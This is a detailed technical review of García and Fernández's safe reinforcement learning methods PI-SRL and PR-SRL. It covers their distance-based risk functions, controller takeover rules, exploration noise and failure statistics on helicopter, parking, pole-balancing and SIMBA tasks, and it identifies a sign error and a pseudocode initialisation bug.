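The agent's goal is to outperform the controller, so an accurate copy of the controller is useful only as a starting policy. In 2019, García and Fernández dropped the copying stage from PR-SRL. The memory starts empty, so every state is unknown and the controller flies the whole first episode. The agent adds cases at the end of each episode instead of during it, so a single flight can add thousands. As the memory fills, the agent takes over more of the flying and starts to explore.

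García and Fernández give two further reasons for the change. The controller acts more often in the early episodes, which should make them safer. A memory built entirely during exploration may also avoid a bias towards the controller's way of doing the task. This second benefit can only be partial, because the first cases still contain the controller's actions.

PI-SRL was run on the helicopter ten times with the copying stage and ten times without it, to test the effect of an empty memory separately from PR-SRL's other new features. The runs that started empty scored lower at first and then reached a similar level. This is evidence that an agent can learn without the copying stage, but not that copying had hindered it. The early scores also favoured the runs with copying, because the comparison didn't count the flights used for it.

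García and Fernández say the agent that starts with an empty memory scores lower early on because the controller does most of the flying. This is only part of the explanation, because the controller by itself scores better than its copy. The agent that starts with the copy must have improved quickly enough to overtake the controller while the other agent was still filling its memory.

The claim that starting with an empty memory makes early learning safer is harder to support. The paper concludes that its experiments demonstrate this, but the two versions of PI-SRL had a similar number of failures when compared directly. PR-SRL crashed less than PI-SRL in later experiments, but it also used a different rule for handing control to the controller, so we can't tell from those results what the empty memory contributed.

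The two statements could both be true, since the claim is about the beginning of learning and the comparison covers the whole learning process. This is plausible given the 2012 helicopter results, where PI-SRL's crashes came at later stages of learning, so making the beginning safer would have prevented few crashes. To settle the question, an experimenter would have to count the failures in the early episodes separately, including any during copying.

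An engineer may still want the copying stage, to have a usable policy before taking any risks. García and Fernández describe PI-SRL as completely safe if it stops after copying, and exploration is then optional. An agent that starts with an empty memory has no policy of its own until it starts exploring.

### When nearby states need different actions

Both algorithms assume that nearby states have similar optimal actions, so an action stored for one state is useful in choosing actions for its neighbours. They also assume that similar actions in similar states have similar effects. Otherwise, reusing an action from a closely matching state could still produce an unexpected result.

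An obstacle can break the first assumption. Two cars a few centimetres apart may have to steer in opposite directions to pass a post on different sides. García and Fernández report that PI-SRL handled the obstacle in the parking task, where θ was small. Physical contact can break the second assumption, because a robot whose foot just touches a step will end up in a very different state from one whose foot just misses it. Reducing θ helps in both situations, but the agent then needs more cases to cover the same space. If the memory becomes too large, the engineer has to raise θ again and accept a less accurate policy.

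The distance formula adds up metres, metres per second and angles as if they were the same unit, so the choice of units affects which states count as known. In the car parking task, the car moves 0.5 metres per step, yet the published θ is 0.01. García and Fernández presumably rescaled the variables first, but they don't report how. Also, if the program stores angles as plain numbers, the formula treats headings of 1 degree and 359 degrees as 358 degrees apart, when they differ by only 2.

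This can affect safety in the helicopter task. A tilt at the 30-degree crash limit changes the stored orientation by only about 0.26. If the variables are unscaled, as the threshold θ of 0.3 suggests, a state at the crash limit is within the threshold of an otherwise identical level state, and the agent would treat it as known. A helicopter that tips over usually also gains speed and rotation, which increases the distance, so the agent may still recognise the state as unknown in time. But García and Fernández assume that the known region contains no error states, and the threshold alone doesn't guarantee that.

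An engineer could give tilt more weight in the formula or have a program learn a suitable distance measure from data. García and Fernández mention the second option but leave it outside the scope of both papers. They also limit their method to tasks where someone can define a meaningful distance between states.

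## Deciding when the controller takes over

PI-SRL and PR-SRL both use the distance from the current state to the nearest stored one to decide whether the agent or the baseline controller flies the helicopter. PI-SRL hands control to the baseline when this distance exceeds a threshold θ, while PR-SRL chooses between them at random, as in π-reuse, with probabilities that depend on the distance.

### The original π-reuse rule

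In π-reuse (Fernández and Veloso, 2006), the agent takes the old policy's action with probability ψ at each step. Otherwise, it uses the new policy, mixed with some random actions so that it keeps exploring.

The agent randomly chooses at every step whether to reuse the old behaviour, so it never commits to several steps of that behaviour in advance. Fernández and Veloso consider this an advantage over methods that reuse behaviour in blocks, because those methods need someone to specify when each block may start and when it must stop.

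The probability ψ shrinks during the episode. If the first step is step 0, its value at step h is

ψₕ = υʰψ

where υ is a number slightly below 1. In their example, an episode lasts 100 steps, ψ starts at 1 and υ is 0.95. The old policy certainly chooses the first action. By step 14 its share has fallen to 49 per cent and by step 50 to 8 per cent. Over the whole episode it supplies about 20 of the 100 actions, and at the start of the next episode ψ goes back to 1.

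The amount of random exploration changes too. When the agent is not following the old policy, it acts at random with probability ψₕ and otherwise takes the new policy's best action. At step 14 this gives 49 per cent old policy, 25 per cent random actions and 26 per cent new policy. By step 50 the new policy has 85 per cent. (Readers who compare the papers should know that ε is the share of greedy actions in this one and the share of random actions in the 2019 paper.)

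This schedule suits a robot looking for a goal in an office. The robot gets its reward only at the goal, and what it learns spreads backwards from there, so the new policy should become reliable first in the last steps of an episode. The old policy controls the robot during the early steps, then the new one takes over.

A hovering helicopter has no goal to reach, and a gust in the ninth minute is as dangerous as one in the first. With υ at 0.95, the controller would supply about 20 of the 6,000 actions in a flight, nearly all in the first five or six seconds, and an untrained agent would supply the rest.

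### From time to distance

García and Fernández kept the random draw but replaced ψ with a risk function, ϱ, which depends on where the helicopter is instead of how long it has been flying. At each step, PR-SRL finds the nearest stored state and calculates the risk from the distance to it. The controller acts with probability ϱ; otherwise, the agent performs the stored action with a little random noise added.

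Matthew Taylor, Halit Bener Suay and Sonia Chernova had already used π-reuse in 2011 to bring human demonstrations into reinforcement learning. García and Fernández object that, in that version, the probability of following the teacher does not depend on how confident the teacher or the learner is.

PR-SRL needs no decay factor because the controller acts less often as the memory fills. In the first episode there is no stored state to measure from, so the program has to treat the distance as infinite. The number of controller steps then keeps falling over the first 50 episodes, while in PI-SRL, which normally starts with a copy of the controller, it hardly changes.

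### Why a switch at θ can come too late

PI-SRL's risk function has only two values. If d is the distance to the nearest stored state, then

ϱ = 0 if d < θ, and ϱ = 1 otherwise.

The controller takes over as soon as the helicopter enters an unknown state and keeps acting until it returns to a known one. PI-SRL encountered about 667 unknown states per flight, and the controller acted in all of them. The agent therefore never explored outside known states, but PI-SRL still crashed the helicopter sometimes.

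García and Fernández attribute these crashes to timing. A helicopter may already be about to crash when it crosses θ, in which case the controller's advice only delays the accident.

A good controller can fail in this way. For example, suppose the helicopter is drifting away from its target at 4 metres per second and the controller can reduce that speed by 1 metre per second every second. Stopping takes 4 seconds, during which the helicopter drifts another 8 metres. If the controller takes over when the helicopter is 13 metres from the target, the helicopter would need to reach 21 metres to stop, but it crashes at 20. If the controller takes over at 11 metres, the helicopter stops safely at 19.

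This requires the memory to contain fast states far from the target, because otherwise the agent would have called the controller much earlier. A memory copied from a safe controller is unlikely to contain such states, but exploration extends the known region and can extend it towards the crash limits.

If the variables are unscaled, a helicopter that only tilts is still within θ of a level stored state when it reaches the crash limit, so PI-SRL's risk stays at 0 until the crash.

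### The smooth risk function

PR-SRL replaces the switch with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises gradually from near 0 to near 1. The steepness k sets how abruptly it rises. García and Fernández also move the curve to the left by θ/k, so that the controller starts to act more often before the helicopter reaches θ. With that shift, the function is

ϱ = 1 − 1 / (1 + eᶻ), where z = (k/θ)(d + θ/k − θ)

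The second expression simplifies to z = k(d/θ − 1) + 1. For the helicopter, with θ = 0.3 and k = 6, a state at a distance of 0.15 has z = 6 × (0.5 − 1) + 1 = −2. Since e⁻² is about 0.135, the risk is 1 − 1/1.135, or 0.12. The controller acts on about one step in eight at that distance.

The same calculation for other distances and values of k gives these probabilities that the controller acts:

| Distance to nearest stored state | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 6 | k = 12 | PI-SRL |
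|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12% | 0.7% | 0.002% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 62% | 38% | 12% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 0.30 (θ) | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% | switches to 100% |
| 0.45 | 82% | 92% | 98% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.60 | 88% | 98% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 100% |

At θ, z is always 1, so the risk is 0.73 for any k. Away from θ, a high k brings the curve close to PI-SRL's switch, and a low k flattens it.

This rule works better for the tilting helicopter. When k is 6, the controller acts in about 18 per cent of steps at a tilt of 20 degrees and 54 per cent at the 30-degree limit. When k is 12, it acts in only 2 and 34 per cent of steps, so most of the extra help comes when the helicopter is almost too tilted to recover.

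How much earlier a smooth curve brings in the controller depends on the helicopter's path. The threshold θ is about the distance the helicopter covers in one ordinary step. If it flies straight out of the known region, it crosses the whole rising part of the curve in roughly a tenth of a second, so a smooth curve gives very little extra warning. The curve helps more when the helicopter stays near the edge of the known region, because the controller then acts every few steps and can keep pulling it back.

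### A sign error in the formula

The university's postprint of the 2019 paper gives the formula with d − θ/k − θ instead of the d + θ/k − θ used above. The paper's pseudocode has the same minus sign. This sign shifts the curve to the right, but the text says the shift is to the left and explains why it should be.

The difference is large enough to matter for safety. With the printed sign, z is −1 at θ, so the risk there is 0.27 instead of 0.73, and an agent just outside the known region would explore in 73 per cent of its steps. If an engineer copied the formula as printed, the controller would take over later than it would with no shift.

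The reported results show which version the experiments used. García and Fernández counted two kinds of mistake, defined relative to θ: steps in which the agent explored although the state was unknown, and steps in which the controller acted although the state was known. They ran PR-SRL with k = 12, first with an unshifted curve and then with the shifted one:

| Steps per flight, k = 12 | Unshifted | Shifted |
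|---|---|---|
| Agent explores in an unknown state | 122.31 | 46.55 |
| Controller acts in a known state | 482.91 | 739.36 |

The first number fell by 62 per cent and the second rose by 53 per cent. A shift to the left must lower the first and raise the second, and a shift to the right would do the opposite.

The sizes of the reported changes are also plausible for a left shift. If the helicopter spent equal time at every distance around θ, the number of steps of each kind would be proportional to an area between the curve and the step function. Beyond θ, that area is (θ/k) × ln 2 for the unshifted curve and (θ/k) × ln(1 + e⁻¹) for the one shifted left, a reduction of 55 per cent. Inside θ, the area grows by 89 per cent. The helicopter doesn't actually spend equal time at every distance, so an exact match would be surprising. A right shift would have raised the count beyond θ by 89 per cent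 and lowered the count inside θ by 55 per cent, which is far from the reported results.

### What the shift costs

Per flight, the shift removed about 76 exploratory steps in unknown states and added about 256 controller steps in known ones. García and Fernández accept this trade-off because an unnecessary controller step wastes a chance to explore, while exploring in an unknown state can cause a crash.

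The controller flew about 1,078 steps per flight with the unshifted curve, 483 in known states and 595 of the 717 in unknown ones. If the number of unknown states stayed about the same after the shift, the controller's total rose to around 1,410, more than twice its 667 steps under PI-SRL. The agent therefore explored less overall.

Even with the shifted curve, the agent still explores in some unknown states. It takes an average of 46.55 such steps per flight, or about 233,000 over 5,000 flights. In these steps, it adds noise to the action stored with the nearest known state, so its actions are not completely random, even though that state is more than θ away.

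### Why a low k limits improvement

With k = 1, the risk is 0.5 even when the current state is identical to a stored one. The controller therefore flies at least 3,000 of the 6,000 steps on average, however much the agent has learned. This minimum falls to about 715 steps with k = 3, about 40 with k = 6, and one step in every ten flights with k = 12.

If a mediocre controller flies a helicopter half the time, the helicopter can't hover much better than that controller allows. The controller may also undo some of the agent's work by following a good adjustment with a worse one on the next step.

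The way PR-SRL stores experience adds to the problem. Whenever the controller acts, the algorithm treats the state as unknown, even if the memory already has a case nearby. If the flight scores well enough, the algorithm saves each of these states with the controller's action as a new case. With k = 1, a qualifying flight adds at least 3,000 of these cases on average. At that rate, 17 qualifying flights would fill the helicopter's memory of 49,735 cases with the behaviour that the agent is supposed to improve on.

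García and Fernández found that low values of k reduced the reward from the start of learning. They describe low values as more cautious, which is true close to the stored states, but beyond θ low values are less cautious. At a distance of 0.60, an agent with k = 1 still explores in 12 per cent of its steps. If the helicopter stays at that distance for ten steps, the chance that the controller flies all ten is 28 per cent with k = 1, 83 per cent with k = 3 and 99 per cent with k = 6. A recovery that needs a second of uninterrupted control is therefore much less likely with k = 1.

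When the paper introduces the formula, it warns that a lower k makes the agent more likely to treat unknown states as known, but in the results it concludes that a lower k makes this less likely. Both can be true if the first claim is about a given unknown state and the second is about a whole flight. With a low k, the controller acts so often inside the known region that the helicopter probably leaves it less often.

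### Failures at each setting

With the shifted curve, García and Fernández recorded no helicopter crashes at k = 1, 3 or 6, but some at k = 12. They averaged the counts over ten training runs of 5,000 flights for each setting. Bankruptcies in SIMBA followed the same pattern over ten runs of 100 episodes each.

In both tasks, the agent with k = 6 earned about as much as PI-SRL, which did fail. Agents with lower values of k earned less. García and Fernández therefore recommend 6 as a good intermediate value, but they tested no values between 6 and 12, so failures could begin anywhere in that range.

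The unshifted curve produced helicopter crashes, which García and Fernández attribute to exploration in unknown states. At k = 6, however, it produced fewer crashes than PI-SRL for a similar reward. Their explanation cannot account for PI-SRL's crashes, because PI-SRL never explores in unknown states. The late takeover is the most likely cause.

The experiments don't show whether the curve has to be smooth. PR-SRL calls the controller earlier than PI-SRL, but it also calls it more often and starts with an empty memory. García and Fernández didn't test a hard switch at a distance of 0.25, the midpoint of the shifted curve for k = 6, which would also bring the controller in earlier. If that switch also avoided crashes, an engineer could do without the random draw, and the controller would keep control until the helicopter had recovered.

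To choose k for a new task, they suggest starting at 1 and raising it in steps to a maximum of 12, stopping as soon as the learned policy is good enough. An experimenter who is satisfied with k = 6, for example, does not need to fly with k = 12. If no value of k produces a good enough policy, the experimenter increases the exploration noise tenfold and starts again from k = 1.

This procedure is sensible, but each setting requires a separate training run. The suggested starting noise is 10,000 times smaller than the noise in the helicopter experiments, so starting there and trying four values of k at each level could take 20 runs. At 5,000 ten-minute flights per run, that is almost two years of continuous flying. García and Fernández avoided the search by using the noise level at which PI-SRL had earned the highest reward in 2012, when crashes were harmless.

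### What zero failures can establish

At k = 6, the ten helicopter runs had no crashes in 50,000 flights. The upper end of the 95 per cent interval for the crash rate, calculated with the Wilson formula 3.84/(n + 3.84), is about 0.008 per cent, or one crash in 13,000 flights.

The formula assumes that flights are independent, but flights in the same training run are not. The agent keeps its memory from one flight to the next, so a bad case that enters the memory early can affect thousands of later flights. Counting runs instead of flights is safer. With no crashes in ten runs, the upper end of the interval for the share of runs with a crash is 3.84/13.84, or 28 per cent.

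The second figure is the relevant one for someone with one real helicopter, because a single crash during training ends the project. The ten crash-free runs rule out a method that crashes in most of its runs, since even one that crashed in half of them would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing ten in a row without a crash. But a method that crashed in one run in ten would still complete ten crash-free runs 35 per cent of the time. Bringing the upper limit below 1 per cent would take about 380 crash-free runs, which is feasible only in a simulator.

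SIMBA is weaker evidence than it may seem, because its ten runs include only 1,000 episodes in total. Even if every episode were independent, the true bankruptcy rate could be as high as 0.4 per cent. At that rate, a company that kept learning for 5,000 episodes would go bankrupt about 19 times.

According to the paper's conclusion, PR-SRL can avoid failures completely. But the section on choosing parameters includes the caveat that the guidelines cannot guarantee exploration without failures in every case. The experiments support only this weaker claim.

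*Teaching a humanoid robot to walk faster through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Shafie, 2020) also makes a more modest claim, based on a later test of PR-SRL on a real robot, the small humanoid NAO. The robot started with a safe walking configuration and learned to walk faster. It learned much more quickly than with competing algorithms, and it fell less often. Reducing falls is useful for a robot that can get up again, but merely reducing crashes would not be good enough for a helicopter.

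### Unfamiliar does not mean dangerous

According to the body of the 2019 paper, the risk function measures how likely the agent is to treat a state as unknown, and an unknown state need not be dangerous. The formula supports this account, since its only inputs are a distance and two fixed parameters. The abstract instead describes the function as a way to identify "the probability to end up in failure from a given state", which would mean that a risk of 0.73 is a 73 per cent chance of crashing.

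The risk can be high even when the helicopter is in no particular danger. On the first flight, the memory is empty, so the risk is 1 in every state, including a perfect hover on target, yet a safe controller is flying the helicopter. If the controller takes over in a harmless state, the only drawback is that the agent gets less practice.

The opposite mistake, underestimating the risk, can cause an accident. Suppose the helicopter tilts to 29 degrees during an otherwise good flight and recovers. The tilt lowers the score by less than 0.1 points per step, so the flight can still score well enough for the agent to store it. With k = 6, the estimated risk at 29 degrees is about 50 per cent if the nearest stored state is level but otherwise identical. If the controller acts there and the agent stores the state, the estimate drops to 0.7 per cent, although the helicopter is just as close to crashing.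 The next time it reaches that state, the agent will probably add exploration noise to its action instead of calling the controller.

Wind can make a familiar state dangerous too. The 12 state variables describe the helicopter's motion, position and orientation, but not the wind, so a state that the agent stored on a calm day has the same risk value in a gale, even if the stored action no longer keeps the helicopter level.

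García and Fernández assume that the known region contains no error states, which rules out the worst case at the start of exploration. Someone has to check that the assumption still holds as the agent adds cases.

Geibel and Wysotzki define risk as the probability that an episode ends in an error state. This measures danger directly, so the 29-degree tilt would count as risky however often the agent had reached it. But an agent has to crash repeatedly to estimate this probability. The main argument for using unfamiliarity as a substitute is that García and Fernández's function works from the first flight and needs no crashes.

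Similarity between states can also be used to estimate risk. *Safe reinforcement learning using risk mapping by similarity* (Serrano, Morales and Hernandez-Leal, 2019) applies what an agent has learned about risk in some states to similar states that it has just discovered. The method uses this estimate to adjust the reward, which steers an ordinary learning algorithm away from risky behaviour. It would therefore treat a new state close to a known hazard as risky, whereas PR-SRL would treat it as low-risk because it is close to a familiar state.

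Transferring risk information between similar states works only if those states have similar risks, and only once the agent has some information to transfer. On the first flight it has none unless an engineer supplies it. A combined rule could call the controller when a state is unfamiliar or similar to a recorded hazard. Near misses such as the 29-degree tilt could provide the first records without a crash.

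## Adding exploration noise and keeping only what improves

The agent, not the baseline controller, chooses the action in most steps of a flight. If it only repeated its stored actions, it would never fly better, so it adds a small random change to each action and decides after the flight which changes to keep.

The agent draws the change from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the exploration noise. If the stored action is a, the probability density of trying a′ is

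p(a′) = e^(−(a′ − a)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

About 68 per cent of the actions it tries are within σ of the stored one, and 95 per cent are within 2σ. In car parking, the action is a number between −1 and 1, and 1 turns the wheels by about 45 degrees (0.78 radians). A typical change is therefore 4 degrees of steering when σ is 0.09, and 0.04 degrees when σ is 0.0009.

Small changes keep the agent close to behaviour already known to be safe. But as García and Fernández acknowledged in 2019, the agent can get stuck in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves even though a very different policy would do better. A larger σ can free the agent, but it also causes more failures.

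### One episode, step by step

An episode of PI-SRL's exploration stage goes as follows:

1. At each step, the agent finds the stored case nearest to the current state.
2. If the state is known, the agent adds noise to the stored action and performs the result. It notes a candidate case, made up of the stored state, the new action and the old value.
3. If the state is unknown, the controller acts. The agent notes the current state and the controller's action, with a value of 0 for now.
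4. After the episode, the agent replaces each of these zeros with the return that followed the first visit to that state.
5. The agent compares the episode's total reward with the best total so far. If the episode falls short by more than the update margin Θ, the agent discards all its notes.
6. Otherwise, it adds the unknown states to the case base and tests each changed action separately.
7. If the case base is now too large, the agent deletes the least-used cases.

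PR-SRL follows the same steps, except that a random draw based on the risk function decides between steps 2 and 3.

The return in step 4 is a rough estimate because it comes from a single episode, and it also depends on when the agent first reached the state. Suppose the helicopter loses 13 points per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99 (the papers don't report the γ they used). A state first reached early in the flight gets a value of about −1,300, but the same state first reached ten steps before the end gets about −124, because the sum stops when the episode does. The second value is much too high. With this γ, the distortion mainly affects states first reached in the last few hundred steps.

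### Testing a changed action

To test a change, the agent calculates the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward for the step, V(s) is the stored value of the state and V(s′) is the value of the next state. The first two terms estimate the return after the new action, and V(s) is the return the agent expected. If δ is positive, the action turned out better than expected, so the agent stores it in place of the old action and raises the value to V(s) + αδ, where the learning rate α is between 0 and 1. If δ is zero or negative, the agent changes nothing.

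Suppose V(s) is −500, the new action gets a reward of −3, and the next state has a value of −490. With γ at 0.99, the new estimate is −3 − 485.1 = −488.1, so δ is 11.9 and the agent keeps the new action. If α is 0.1, V(s) rises to −498.8. If the next state had a value of −510 instead, δ would be −7.9 and the agent would keep the old action.

The rule comes from CACLA (Continuous Actor Critic Learning Automaton), an algorithm that Hado van Hasselt and Marco Wiering published in 2007. They argued that an agent learns little from a bad result about which action to prefer. If the car does worse after steering at 0.25 instead of 0.20, that doesn't mean 0.15 would be better, because 0.20 may already be the best choice.

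CACLA performed well for years before anyone knew what it was optimising. In *Exploiting the Sign of the Advantage Function to Learn Deterministic Policies*, Zimmer and Weng (2019) showed that it approximates the stochastic policy gradient, a standard method that shifts a policy towards actions with above-average returns. They also found that CACLA's updates become less reliable as the number of action variables grows, and can move the agent away from a policy that is already locally optimal.

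The first weakness is that the agent judges several simultaneous changes by a single δ. In the helicopter, it changes all four controls at once, so a harmful change to one control can pass the test along with three helpful ones. In SIMBA, it changes ten variables at once.

Zimmer and Weng also explain why σ should stay small. The agent estimates how good a new policy is from the states it visited while exploring with the old one. Their bound on the error in this estimate grows with σ, with the number of action variables and with the difference between the two policies. The bound relies on the assumption, also made in PI-SRL, that similar actions have similar effects.

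Their analysis applies only loosely to PI-SRL, which replaces the stored action completely, while CACLA moves its policy only part of the way towards a successful action. A lull in the wind can make a slightly worse action look better, and PI-SRL will then store it. The agent may also test several changes to the same case after one flight. It goes through them in order, so the last one to pass stays in memory, even if an earlier one had a larger δ. A small σ limits the damage from any one mistake because it keeps the new action close to the old one.

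### Stored values can only rise

PI-SRL also differs from CACLA in how it updates values, a difference the papers don't discuss. According to *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Neural Networks*, CACLA adjusts its value estimates at every step and uses the sign of δ only to decide whether to change the policy. In the published pseudocode of PI-SRL and PR-SRL, the value of a known state changes only when δ is positive, so the stored values can rise but never fall.

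Suppose wind makes the estimate for some state −480 half the time and −520 the other half. CACLA's value would settle near the true average of −500. PI-SRL discards every −520, so its value climbs towards −480.

An inflated value makes the test stricter for that state. A change that makes things 10 points worse gives estimates of −490 and −530. It would pass half the time against the correct value of −500, but never against an inflated value of −480. But the test becomes too easy for the state visited just before, because the inflated value is part of that state's estimate. That state's value then rises too, and the error spreads backwards.

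The only correction is to delete the case, which happens when the agent rarely uses it. The published results show that the effect doesn't stop the agent from improving in these tasks. An engineer could avoid the effect by updating the value after every visit and applying the sign test only to the action.

### The update margin

The update margin Θ stops the agent from learning from bad episodes. García and Fernández set it to 5 per cent of the best total so far. If the best flight scored −13,940.1, the margin is about 697 points, so the agent learns only from flights that score above roughly −14,637.

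The margin has to be 5 per cent of the record's absolute value. If it were 5 per cent of the signed record, −13,940.1, it would be −697, and subtracting it would raise the threshold to −13,243. A flight would then have to beat the record by almost 700 points before the agent could learn from it.

Because Θ is a percentage, the margin shrinks as the helicopter improves. For the safe copy of the controller, which averages −85,130, the margin is 4,257 points, six times the margin for the near-optimal policy. The agent can therefore learn from fairly uneven flights at first and becomes more selective later.

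A single lucky flight can make the threshold too strict, though. If flights average −78,000 with a standard deviation of 12,000 (an invented figure), the best of 100 would typically score around −48,000. The threshold would then be −50,400, and only about one flight in a hundred would qualify. Comparing each flight with recent ones could help, for example by learning from the best fifth of the last 50.

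García and Fernández consider the margin Θ unrelated to risk and say that it affects only how well the agent learns. They also expect it to exclude episodes that end in failure, but it applies only to the score, so whether it excludes a crash depends on the reward. In pole balancing, the agent earns at most 1 point per step, and the copy's average of 9,230 gives a threshold of about 8,770. This threshold excludes any episode in which the pole falls in the first 8,700 steps, but might admit one in which it falls at step 9,500. In the helicopter task, the margin excludes crashes only if the crash penalty is large enough. Discarding every failed episode before checking its score is safer.

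### A starting value that prevents all learning

The pseudocode in both papers sets the best total to 0 before the first episode. The margin is 5 per cent of the best total, so it also starts at 0, and an episode needs a total above 0 to qualify. This works when good episodes have positive totals, as in pole balancing. In the helicopter task every total is negative, so no flight ever qualifies.

If an engineer copied the pseudocode, the two algorithms would fail in different ways. PR-SRL's memory starts empty and would stay empty, so the controller would fly every episode. This would be as safe as the controller itself, and the lack of progress would soon be obvious. PI-SRL starts with a copy of the controller and would keep adding noise to its actions without ever storing a result, so it would risk crashes and learn nothing from them. The published agents did improve at hovering, so the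 experimental code must have started from a different value.

The usual fix is to start from minus infinity, so that the first episode always qualifies. This works only if the margin uses the absolute value. Otherwise the program adds plus infinity to minus infinity. The result is undefined, and in most programming languages any comparison with it is false, so the agent would again learn nothing. Starting from minus infinity also means the agent learns from the first flight even if it crashes, unless the program discards failed episodes.

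A better starting value is the mean cumulative reward of whichever policy flies first, which the engineer has already measured. For PR-SRL, this is the controller's mean of −78,036, which gives a first threshold of about −81,938. For PI-SRL, it should be the copy's mean of −85,130, which gives a threshold of about −89,387. If PI-SRL used the controller's mean instead, an average flight by the copy would fall below the threshold and not qualify.

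### Raising the risk in small steps

García and Fernández recommend starting PR-SRL at σ = 9 × 10⁻⁷ and raising the steepness k from 1 to 12 before each tenfold increase in σ. PI-SRL has no k, so the experimenter raises only σ.

The order makes sense because k and σ affect risk differently. Raising k lets the agent do more of the flying inside the known region but keeps its actions just as close to the stored ones, whereas raising σ makes all of those actions less predictable. With k back at 1, the controller acts often when the agent first tries the larger changes.

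García and Fernández (2019) give σ for their SIMBA experiments as 9 × 10⁻¹ in one place and 9 × 10¹ in another. The second value must be right, because they reused PI-SRL's best setting from 2012, which was 90.

The same starting value doesn't suit every task, because σ is in the units of the action. The best σ for pole balancing is 100 times the starting value of 9 × 10⁻⁷, but for SIMBA, where the actions include prices and advertising budgets, it is 100 million times that value. An experimenter who raised σ tenfold at a time and tested four values of k at each level would need 32 training runs before reaching the best σ for SIMBA. It would be quicker to rescale every action variable to the same range first and choose σ as a fraction of that range.

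The 2012 advice was to stop when the policy is accurate enough or "the amount of damage or injury is high". The second condition doesn't help someone with only one helicopter. The trial flights suggest an earlier warning, namely the highest fraction of its crash limit that any state variable reached. If that figure rises clearly from one setting to the next, the experimenter should stop even if nothing has crashed. The experimenter should also stop when a higher σ no longer improves the reward, because in all four tasks further increases only added failures.

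Both papers suggest that a future version could adjust σ automatically. The 2012 paper suggests raising σ when the known states are far from the error states and lowering it when they are close. The 2019 paper suggests using the distance from unknown states instead, which the agent can measure without knowing where the error states are.

### Results at different noise levels

García and Fernández tested PI-SRL at several values of σ, each ten times the one before, and averaged the results over ten runs. In each task, the reward rose with σ up to a point. Beyond that point, failures increased and the reward levelled off or fell.

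| Task | Highest σ reported without failures | σ with the highest reward | Result at that σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car parking | 0.0009 | 0.09 | 3,053.37 points and 78.8 collisions in 500 trials |
| Pole balancing | not stated | 0.00009 | failures concentrated in the early trials |
| Helicopter | 0.0009 | 0.009 | −7.57 × 10⁷ points in 5,000 flights, few crashes |
| SIMBA | 9 | 90 | 6,693.58 in 100 episodes, few bankruptcies |

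On the helicopter task, the agent's total of −7.57 × 10⁷ points over 5,000 flights averages −15,140 per flight. The controller averages −78,036, so the agent removed about 81 per cent of the penalty. A motionless helicopter would get the agent's average score if it hovered 1.6 metres from its target, and the controller's if it hovered 3.6 metres away.

This mean covers all of training, including the early flights, so the agent must have improved quickly. If its later flights were as good as the near-optimal policy's (−13,940), the rest of the penalty equals that of only about 84 flights at the original copy's level.

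The medium setting, σ = 0.0009, is more relevant to anyone with a real helicopter. None of the ten runs had a crash, and the total reward was −18.01 × 10⁷, or −36,020 per flight. This removed 54 per cent of the controller's penalty. Crashes begin between 0.0009 and 0.009, but García and Fernández tested no values in that range. A value such as 0.003 might have earned much of the remaining reward without crashing. PR-SRL later avoided crashes at 0.009 by calling the controller earlier and more often.

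In car parking, the agent hit something in 79 of 500 trials at the best σ, almost one in six. It earned 3,053 points in total, compared with about 2,375 for the controller alone, if the controller earns its average of 4.75 points in each of 500 trials. But the agent's total is hard to reconcile with the published reward. The car starts 20.8 metres from the centre of the garage and loses 0.1 points for each 0.5-metre step, so even a perfect trial earns only about 6 points. Five hundred perfect trials would earn about 3,000 points, less than the agent's reported total. That total must include something that the description leaves out, so it is better for comparing settings within the experiment than for measuring the improvement over the controller.

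The car's paths are clearer evidence of improvement. PI-SRL had copied the controller's route, which passed the obstacle on its upper side and was the longest way round. After 50 trials at high σ, the agent had found a shorter route on the same side, closer to the obstacle. After 100 trials, it had also found an even shorter one on the lower side. By trial 200, the memory no longer held any cases for the upper route. The agent had switched sides even though each change to its steering was small.

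The shorter routes brought the known states closer to the error states. In pole balancing, the known states instead moved away from the error states, and the failure rate at the best σ more than halved, with 126 failures in the first 4,000 trials and 117 in the last 8,000. Whether exploration becomes safer with time therefore depends on the task, because if the best policy passes close to an obstacle, the agent will keep exploring there.

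SIMBA's total of 6,693.58 has no unit. If it is in hundreds of thousands of euros, the agent made an average profit of 6.69 million euros per episode, 28 per cent more than the controller's 5.24 million. That unit is plausible because the neighbouring powers of ten would give 0.67 million or 67 million, both much further from the controller's profit.

### Two other methods with the same controller

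García and Fernández compared PI-SRL with two earlier methods and gave both of them access to the controller's behaviour.

José Antonio Martín H. and Javier de Lope developed the evolutionary method and used it to win the helicopter event at the 2009 Reinforcement Learning Competition. It breeds neural networks, starting with a population that includes several trained to imitate controllers that don't crash. One of those controllers is PI-SRL's baseline. The method makes only tiny changes when it mutates or combines networks, much as PI-SRL relies on a small σ. Once breeding begins, though, no controller takes over when a network flies badly. The networks also can't be used to tell whether a state is familiar, because their weights contain nothing like a list of known states.

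For the helicopter, the evolutionary method scored slightly higher than PI-SRL, with a total of −7.13 × 10⁷, or −14,260 per flight, but it crashed far more often. All its crashes came early in training, while PI-SRL's came later. In car parking, the two methods ended up with similar policies, but PI-SRL got there sooner and had fewer collisions. In pole balancing and SIMBA, the evolutionary method had the most failures of the three methods.

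The risk-sensitive method is the one that Geibel and Wysotzki proposed in 2005 in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*. The agent learns the probability ρ of ending in an error state alongside the usual value V, and chooses actions by a combination of the two:

V_ξ = ξV − ρ

The parameter ξ sets how much the return matters compared with the risk. If ξ is 0, the agent only tries to avoid failure. If ξ is 0.01, an extra 100 points of return count for as much as the difference between certain safety and a certain crash.

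The original method handled only a limited set of actions, so García and Fernández adapted it to continuous ones. They gave it the same type of memory and random exploration as PI-SRL, and filled the memory with the safe copy of the controller. The controller therefore provided the starting policy but did not act as a fallback.

In the helicopter task, the agent hovered better but crashed more with ξ at 0.4 than with ξ at 0 or 0.01. At all three settings, it crashed more and scored lower than PI-SRL at its best σ. In pole balancing with ξ at 0, the agent took around 6,000 episodes to learn the risk function. After that, it failed less often but balanced the pole poorly.

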